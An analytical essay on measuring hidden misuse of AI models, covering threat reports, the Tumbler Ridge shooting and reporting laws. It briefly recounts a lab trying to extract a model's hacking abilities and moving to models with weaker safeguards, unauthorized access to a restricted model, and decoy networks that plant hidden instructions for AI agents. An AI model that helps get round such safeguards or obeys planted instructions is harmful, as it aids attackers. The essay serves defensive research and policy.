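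Individual cheats are probably also easier to notice. A teacher knows how a student normally writes, and a magazine editor reads the submissions. CNET and the university published the text under their own names. The victim of a break-in, however, usually can't tell whether a model was involved.

Spammers fall somewhere in between. They have to reach many people, so somebody will see the messages but may not trace them to a model. OODA Loop describes AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write individual messages promoting dubious search optimisation services. It reached 80,000 websites and went unnoticed for four months. OpenAI closed the account only after the security firm SentinelOne reported it.

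It was reasonable to conclude from the absence of public evidence that clumsy misuse was not happening on a large scale. The harmless cases show that by early 2023 reporters were interested in machine-written text and readers could often recognise it. If thousands of scammers had been sending messages full of a model's typical mistakes, somebody would probably have documented at least one. But the lack of reports was almost no evidence against espionage, careful fraud or malware.

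### How the claim held up

Evidence of hidden misuse was already public when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. A year earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. If outsiders had been able to see what these actors were doing, Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably have had some cases to cite.

OpenAI's account gave a rough total and a few examples of purposes, but it named no actors and documented no cases. It therefore doesn't flatly contradict the claim that "not one" case has been documented. Some of the conduct may not have been malicious, though spam for dubious medical products could cost buyers money or delay proper treatment.

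But the announcement undermines their reason for dismissing hidden misuse. OpenAI said in March 2022 that it was looking for ways to share statistics on such incidents, and asked what kinds it might still be failing to detect. It didn't publish its account of the five state-linked groups until February 2024. For almost two years, anyone who looked only for publicly documented cases would have found very few, while OpenAI had records of hundreds of attempts.

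In June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher revealed that he had further trained GPT-J, the model they named, on posts from a 4chan message board known for racism. The Gradient (2022) reports that he then ran bots that posed as people on the board and wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days. Users worked out from the posting rate that they were dealing with a bot. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the hosting site Hugging Face removed it.

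Kilcher called it a prank, and whether it was malicious depends on what he intended. He defended himself with another argument from silence, asking his critics for one concrete instance of harm. The Gradient's writer compared this to releasing a malware toolkit and saying a few days later that nobody had shown any damage. The comparison is fair because hardly anyone has had time to misuse a model within days of its release, and a victim of online abuse can't tell which model produced it.

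Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they could be wrong, and that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious misuse were still conspicuously absent after a few more months. Four months later the press was writing about WormGPT, which its seller said ran on GPT-J. Reports were therefore no longer absent, although this was evidence of demand rather than of harm.

Much more serious cases followed, though mostly with better models. In July 2025, for example, criminals using Claude stole data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). We can't infer from such cases how much misuse there was before March 2023, because models had since improved and far more people were using them. But the later cases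 show that the lack of documented cases in 2023 was a poor guide to what criminals would soon do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about scale have held up better, particularly for propaganda. As they expected, distribution still matters more than the supply of text. OpenAI and Anthropic have found that most of the influence operations they disrupted attracted few real readers. The Decoder reports that a pro-Russian campaign used ChatGPT to promote the AfD party in Germany, and that OpenAI judged its overall reach to be limited.

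OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to carry them out. It also says that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If "millions" means at least two million and the ratio is no more than three to one, people would be using ChatGPT to carry out scams more than 650,000 times a month. OpenAI may not have calculated the two figures in the same way, and a single network could account for a large share of those uses. Even so, the estimate suggests far more misuse than the few dozen operations that OpenAI has described publicly.

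Narayanan and Kapoor thought the greatest threat in fraud and disinformation was personalised conversation rather than cheap text. The dating apps on which Claude sent over two million messages in two weeks fit that prediction well. But their argument did not cover breaking into computers, which has produced many of the worst cases since.

### The silence about Fable and Mythos

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that only one of its misuse cases, which concerned illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest models at the time. Because Anthropic selected the cases for being notable, it may have found other misuse of these models and left it out. For cyber operations, it also stated that it had found no malicious activity on either model, which is better evidence than the lack of such cases in the report.

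There are at least four possible explanations for the finding, and they have different implications.

An absence of public evidence is a stronger sign that misuse is rare when the developer monitors its models. Anthropic kept 30 days of records for Fable, so it was better able to notice slow or scattered misuse of Fable than of its older models. If misuse of Fable had been as common as misuse of Opus, these records should have made it easier to find.

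Safeguards could also explain the finding by making misuse rare, rather than by making it visible. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Fable blocks cybersecurity tasks or passes them to less powerful models. Anthropic's account of Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab and apparently the one exception, supports this explanation. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

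That is good evidence that the safeguards deterred one determined user, but it also shows misuse moving to other models rather than stopping. Fable's use of fallback models also makes misuse harder to count. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Fable falls back on another model in less than 5% of sessions. If a criminal asks Fable for malware and a weaker model answers, an investigator could reasonably record the case as misuse of the weaker model. It would also be surprising if nobody had tried to use the most capable public Claude model to help with an attack. The finding is more believable as a claim about sustained operations than about individual requests.

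Restricted access probably explains most of the lack of public reports of Mythos misuse. Only about 200 organisations could use it before Fable's release, and *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 also went only to vetted partners. Someone who already thought these partners were unlikely to misuse the models would learn little from hearing that Anthropic had found no misuse.

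Restrictions on access can fail, however. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says they kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier. These reports don't show that the group harmed anyone. But the public learned of the access because somebody talked to a reporter, and a group that meant harm would have had more reason to keep quiet.

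The fourth explanation is that Fable had hardly been available. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the company disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone because the US government had barred it from giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Fable was back by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The public could use it for only about nine weeks of the nine months that Anthropic's report covers.

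Suppose, in the analyst's example, that 20 groups begin misusing Fable as soon as they can, and that each has a 20% chance of being detected over a full year, spread evenly. After nine weeks there is about a 46% chance that none has been detected, so silence would lower her belief from 50% to only 32%, compared with 1% after a year. If no one can notice an operation for its first four weeks, roughly as long as the stolen-key cases lasted, her belief would fall only to 39%. Better records could make up for some of the lost time. If they raised each group's yearly chance of detection to 50%, and there were no initial delay, nine weeks of silence would lower her belief to about 8%.

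The finding is therefore fairly good evidence that no large, persistent operation was relying on Fable in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence that Fable's safeguards can keep such operations away for long. The same result from a full year of public access, with the same monitoring, would be much stronger evidence.

### Estimating the hidden share from overlapping lists

So far the detection probability has been a guess. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can work for threat actors if two watchers keep separate lists.

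Suppose that one company has found 60 groups and another has found 50, with 15 groups on both lists. The second company found 15 of the first company's 60, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all groups, its 50 must be a quarter of the total:

estimated total = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

The two lists contain 95 different groups (60 + 50 − 15), so if the total is about 200, about 105 groups, or a little over half, are missing from both. Because the overlap is only 15, chance could change this estimate considerably. Even if the method's assumptions hold, a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 130 to 260 groups in total.

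Such lists would also help an analyst judge how much it means when companies find no misuse. If two companies together find 95 out of 200 groups, each group has a nearly 50% chance of being detected. It would be almost impossible for 20 such groups to all escape both companies, so if neither company found anyone misusing a new model, the analyst could practically rule out 20 groups of the kind the companies can detect.

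The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a group more likely to appear on the other. Providers break that assumption when they share tips, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. Suppose the second company in the example found 5 of the 15 shared groups only because the first company tipped it off. Without the tip, it would have found 45 groups, 10 of them on the first list, and the estimate would be (60 × 45) / 10, or 270, instead of 200. Tips increase the overlap, which makes the hidden share look smaller than it is.

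Careless groups have a similar effect. Both companies tend to catch them, which increases the overlap between the groups each company finds and makes both seem better at finding groups in general than they are.

A more basic limit is that neither list can include people whom neither company could see. If another 100 groups ran open-weight models on their own machines and never used a hosted service, the lists would be the same. The estimate would still be 200 when the true number was 300, and more than two thirds of the groups would be on neither list. A third list would help only if it came from a different kind of source, such as police seizures or malware recovered from victims.

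Other errors make the estimate too high by reducing the overlap between the two companies' lists. A group that uses only one company's models can't appear on the other's list. This may be less of a problem than it once was, because OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting threat actors who seemed to use several models. Analysts could also fail to recognise the same group under two names, so both companies would need to agree on what counts as one group and compare their lists in confidence.

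Even with a perfect estimate of the number of groups, we wouldn't know how much harm was hidden. EleutherAI, the research collective that made GPT-J, argued for releasing large models partly because it expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. The figure was a guess and may be far off. But if harm is anywhere near that concentrated, one missing group could do more harm than all the groups on both lists combined, and the most capable groups are the most likely to be missing.

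### When the number of reports goes up

People can make the opposite mistake and treat a rise in reports as a rise in misuse. Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse in each of two years, but providers publish 5% of them in the first year and 20% in the second. The number of published cases goes from 5 to 20 while misuse stays the same. Even if misuse had fallen by half in the second year, published cases would have doubled from 5 to 10.

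The growth of threat reports since 2024 can be misread in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes Anthropic's September report as the company's most detailed account of misuse. A longer report may reflect more misuse, but also more investigators, better tools or a decision to be more open. Malicious use has probably grown, since many more people now use AI and the models can do more, but we can't infer how much from the length of the reports.

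Finding one case can also lead a company to find more. After the extortion campaign of July 2025, Anthropic built a classifier for that kind of activity and a new method for finding similar operations. Any later increase in detected extortion cases would partly reflect these new tools. To measure the change in misuse itself, Anthropic could also run the classifier on older conversations, if it still had them, and compare the two periods.

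## Who has to report misuse, and what would bring more of it to light?

Misuse can be missing from public evidence because nobody noticed it, or because a company noticed it and told nobody outside. A disclosure law can help only with the second problem, because a company can't report misuse that its monitoring missed. A school shooting in Canada in February 2026 involved both problems.

### Tumbler Ridge

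On 10 February an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT about eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which it required before referring a case to the police.

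The attacker also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. A stricter duty to report could have alerted the police to the first account, but not to the second, because OpenAI didn't know about it.

The public learned of the ban from *The Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reported that some of the posts described gun violence and alarmed OpenAI's staff, according to CP24 (2026). In MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), the RCMP, Canada's national police force, confirms that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting. The provincial government says OpenAI met its officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged beforehand, and didn't mention the account. A day later, the company asked for a contact at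 the RCMP, according to Seek Your Sounds.

People still disagree about why OpenAI didn't call the police in 2025. The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports the families' claim that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had judged the attacker a credible and imminent threat and recommended contacting the police. OpenAI says the account didn't meet its criteria. The families' complaint cites the newspaper's account of the company's internal discussions, so the complaint and that account aren't independent evidence. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports thirty further complaints in September. These cases could make internal documents public. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) says an inquest will also examine the role of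 AI.

We also don't know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the attacker from several mental health calls, and had once seized guns from the home and later returned them. US prosecutors allege that she discussed her preparations with an American man from November 2025, five months after the ban, so she may not have had a definite plan in June. But a warning could have given the police a reason to recheck her access to guns.

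### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

The letter says that OpenAI had started refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of this work began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in use before the shooting, rechecking old bans might have led OpenAI to contact the police in time, but the letter doesn't give the date of the change. That possibility is a reason to review old cases whenever a threshold changes. Solomon later said that OpenAI would apply its new standards retroactively, but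 the company didn't specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). The Logic reports that Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests. Even with an earlier figure, we couldn't take a rise in referrals as evidence of more violent plans, because OpenAI had lowered its threshold for referrals. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't said which numbers it will include.

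The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June (DLA Piper, 2026). It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful conversations and have protocols for crises involving violence or self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). Companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis (Digital Watch, *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*). A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police (GALA, a lawyers' network).

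The bill is not yet law. A parliamentary committee was still holding hearings in early December, when Geist (2026) raised concerns in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* about how much the bill leaves to later regulations.

### Should companies tell the police more often?

Companies disclose most bans only to the banned user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says so, and says the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people.

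The argument for more referrals is that a banned user can still carry out the plan, and the company may be the only one to have seen the threat. In March 2026 a Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argues that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and that Canada needs a national minimum.

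The argument against wider reporting is that most people who write about violence won't commit any. OpenAI says it avoids excessive enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing. Rijo reports that police held a Brazilian farmer for 54 days after a referral and accused him of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his side of the conversation without ChatGPT's replies. Fear of being reported may also stop people from discussing violent thoughts with a service that could have directed them to help.

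Suppose a company refers 200 people to the police and could refer 2,000 by lowering its threshold. If the extra 1,800 included three who would otherwise attack somebody, the police would have to look into 600 people for each attacker. Some would consider that worthwhile, particularly if the police could make discreet checks before visiting anyone. If the extra 1,800 included no attackers, the company would have exposed them to the police without preventing any more attacks. Nobody has published the figures that would show which example is closer to the truth. OpenAI could help by reporting what happened after each referral, including those where the police found no danger.

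The legal threshold also affects companies' incentives. A commentary on the bill in The Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and large fines give companies strong reason to avoid being found in breach. A company would probably report too many people, since it would be fined for missing an attacker but not for causing an unnecessary police visit. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. A clear standard, with penalties for careless referrals as well as missed ones, would partly answer this objection.

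Fraud and hacking need a different reporting rule from violence, because there is rarely a single dangerous person to stop and the useful information is often a list of victims or web addresses. An AI company can warn a business that someone has stolen its passwords without sending the police anyone's private conversations.

### What the law requires now

Three laws on advanced AI contain duties to report incidents, but none was designed to count ordinary crime.

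California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The important category for misuse is harm from a catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime by an AI acting autonomously, or loss of control of a model.

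Ordinary fraud and hacking fall far below that threshold. The losses reported in all AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025 totalled $893 million, so they would not have qualified even if a single incident had caused them all. The use of Claude to extort 17 organisations that year probably wouldn't have qualified either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it covers much the same incidents as SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's usual 15 days.

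The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report serious incidents, which include a single death, serious harm to property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that shut down a hospital could qualify, but a typical romance scam probably wouldn't. The Act covers incidents that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to, and companies and regulators could disagree about whether that includes a crime someone committed with a model's help.

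| Law | Would ordinary fraud or hacking have to be reported? | Who receives the reports? | What would the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | A summary from the state, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Usually not, unless it causes serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
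| Canada's Bill C-34, if passed | Not case by case | The new regulator would oversee companies | Companies' safety plans and some statistics |

Even a reportable incident might not become public, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that state legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed. Researchers will have to rely on the state's summary, which may contain little information if only a few companies have reported anything.

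None of the three laws in force or about to take effect would have required OpenAI to report the account it banned in June 2025, because they mainly cover harm that has already happened or dangers on a much larger scale. SB 53 also protects some employees who raise concerns, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk sets the same high threshold for that protection. An employee who went to the police about one potentially violent user would therefore have to rely on other laws.

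Canada's bill would instead have companies publish their policies and internal statistics, without having to report each incident, according to The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. That could tell the public more about common misuse than a law limited to catastrophes. But Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* says that the bill wouldn't require companies to search for harmful content. A company that looked less carefully could have fewer cases to disclose and appear safer. Any reporting duty that depends on what a company knows has this weakness unless somebody checks how carefully it looks.

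The rule is already stricter for child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. OpenAI may send several reports about the same person or image, so this isn't a count of offenders. Still, it shows that a company can report routine misuse in large numbers when the law specifies what to report and where. The same page gives no count of accounts banned for fraud or hacking.

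### Why incident databases have the same gaps as the press

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news, but neither has access to providers' records, so they can't fully make up for companies' silence. The AI Incident Database, the best known, lets anyone submit a case. Most submissions are links to news articles, and editors group those about the same incident. The other database, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to find incidents in the news.

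The AI Incident Database's entry on Tumbler Ridge includes the letter O'Leary sent to the minister. The letter was already public when the database included it, and newspapers had reported the ban. Someone searching the database in autumn 2025 couldn't have found the case, although OpenAI had known about the account since June.

A database built from the news will tend to include cases that involve deaths, famous companies or strange details, and to leave out cases like a small firm paying a forged invoice. It will also miss cases that only a local newspaper covered, especially in a language that few of its contributors read. A burst of press interest can raise the number of entries even when the amount of misuse hasn't changed. These databases are useful for finding examples and comparing how harms happened, but they are poor evidence of how common those harms are.

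Misuse databases could become more useful by recording how each case came to light. If nearly every hacking case came from a provider and nearly every case of violence from a reporter or a court, analysts would know which kinds of cases were likely to be missing. This wouldn't uncover those cases, but it would make analysts less likely to misread the database.

### Opening up the companies' records

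Researchers and officials could learn more about misuse in several ways. These methods differ most in whether they would cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main cost or risk | Does it reach self-hosted models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular counts of bans by harm | How much misuse each provider finds | Misleading comparisons | No |
| Outside audits | How much a provider misses | Auditors could learn or expose ways round the safeguards | No |
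| Identity checks | Who is behind an account, and whether they have come back | Loss of anonymity, and stolen identity documents | No |
| Sharing indicators | Operations spread over several companies | One company's mistake could spread to others | Partly, through websites and malware |
| Researcher access to samples | Misuse that classifiers overlook | Exposure of private conversations | No |
| Decoy systems | Attackers' tools and behaviour | Attackers could use a decoy to harm others | Partly |
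| Questions in police and victim records | AI use in crimes that came to light another way | Extra work and intrusive searches | Yes |

Publishing regular counts of bans would be the easiest improvement. The counts need no personal data, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires OpenAI to publish a report with standard tables, as OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* shows. But one persistent person can account for dozens of bans, so a useful count would include an estimate of how many people or groups were behind them. It would also include how many accounts staff reviewed, how each case came to light and how many users appealed successfully. Companies should also disclose when they changed their rules or classifiers, because otherwise better monitoring would make a company look more dangerous.

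Audits could estimate the share of misuse that a company misses, which counts of known cases can't show. GAO's covert tests showed that outsiders can test safeguards without the companies knowing. An auditor could go further by running 100 test accounts that behave like scammers, with invented victims, and counting how many the company investigates within a month. If it investigated 30, its detection rate for that kind of account would be about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

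The result would apply only to the kinds of misuse the auditors imitated, so a company could catch most of the fake scammers and still miss a skilled spy. But even a rough measured detection rate would be better than the guesses analysts have to use now, and repeating the test would show whether monitoring was improving. Auditors would need legal permission and strict rules about dangerous answers, and the company shouldn't know which accounts were theirs.

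Researchers with access to real conversations could look for misuse that neither auditors nor the company had thought of. A simple random sample would be inefficient, because if one conversation in 100,000 were malicious, a sample of 100,000 would contain none about 37% of the time. Researchers would do better to combine a sample of conversations that the classifiers flagged with a larger sample of those they didn't. The larger sample might concentrate on new accounts or unusual patterns of use. Researchers could then weight the results to estimate the total number of malicious conversations.

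Conversations can identify people even without their names, so researchers would probably have to do this work on the company's own systems and take away only totals. Conversations from customers with zero data retention would still be missing.

Identity checks could have helped detect the second Tumbler Ridge account, since a company that knows who opened one account can recognise the same person opening another. They would also make it harder for fraud networks to create thousands of accounts. But they wouldn't identify people who use stolen API keys or go through resellers, and everyone else, including dissidents with good reason to stay anonymous, would have to trust the company with identity documents. Requiring checks for the riskiest capabilities and for accounts that show signs of abuse seems more proportionate than requiring them for everyone.

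Companies already share some information. Anthropic says it shares findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", which leaves the decision to the company. A standing agreement could cover web domains, malware fingerprints and payment details linked to confirmed misuse, but not conversations. This could also help expose some self-hosted operations, because a propagandist's website can be recognisable even when the model runs on a private server.

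If companies share tips about misuse, a wrongly accused customer could lose access to every major model at once, so companies would need to investigate each tip before acting on it and offer an appeal. They should also record which cases began with a shared tip, because these tips distort estimates of how much misuse goes undetected when those estimates are based on the overlap between lists of known cases.

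### Keeping records for longer

Keeping conversations longer would help investigators reconstruct slow operations and recheck old cases when their methods improve. This might matter in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A company that had deleted everything after 30 days would have had no conversations to review under its new criteria.

The risks fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. A thief who broke into the company could steal more records, and governments could demand more. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025, and 794 in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests that sought the content of conversations. Some of the requests were no doubt part of investigations that most people would support,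 but a user in a country that prosecutes critics could reasonably see the same records as a threat.

A company could get most of the benefit of longer retention by keeping only the records of accounts it has banned for serious harm, for a year or two, and deleting the rest on the normal schedule. It could then recheck past decisions and recognise people who returned. It would still lose the early stages of any operation that nothing had flagged, which is the strongest argument for keeping everyone's conversations longer. Whether that is worth the loss of privacy depends on how many such operations there are. A carefully supervised trial on a small sample could estimate the number before anyone applied the rule to millions of people.

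### Evidence from outside the companies

Measures aimed at hosted models could push some misuse onto models run on private machines. A fall in bans might then mean that misuse had moved instead of declining. To find out, researchers would need evidence that doesn't come from a provider.

Defenders can set up decoys, often called honeypots, for attackers to find. A researcher could leave what looks like an unsecured Ollama server on the internet and record what strangers ask it to do. Another kind of decoy imitates a vulnerable company network and contains hidden instructions that an AI agent might follow but a person would ignore. An intruder that follows them is probably an agent, and the decoy can detect it even if its model runs on the attacker's own computer.

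Honest users have little reason to send requests to a stranger's server, so decoy servers catch few innocent people. But a decoy that gives real answers could help someone commit a crime, and one that always refuses will soon lose its visitors. Decoys also attract only people who look for exposed systems, and someone running a model at home has no reason to look for one.

Police and victim records could bring more misuse to light. The FBI could replace one broad AI label on complaints with separate questions about whether the scammer claimed to use AI, whether the victim suspected it, and whether an investigator found direct evidence, such as prompts or a model on a seized computer. Victims often can't tell, so "don't know" should be a normal answer. Companies that report a data breach could answer similar questions after investigating it.

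The rise in government requests to OpenAI suggests that investigators increasingly think of chatbots as a source of evidence, though we can't tell from the totals how many requests concerned suspected misuse. When police already have lawful access to a suspect's computer, they could also check it for local models. Searching private chats without good reason would be a serious intrusion, but checking for a model during a search that a court has already authorised would be a much smaller additional one.

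The police wouldn't need to do this in every case. They could choose 300 fraud cases at random from those in which they had seized a computer, and have trained examiners look for self-hosted models and signs of how the suspects used them. If the examiners found no such use, and would have recognised it, then fewer than about 1% of comparable cases probably involved it. If they found it in 30 cases, the share would be around 10%. Either result would cover only suspects the police had identified, but it would be the first such estimate that didn't depend on criminals advertising or a provider deciding to publish.
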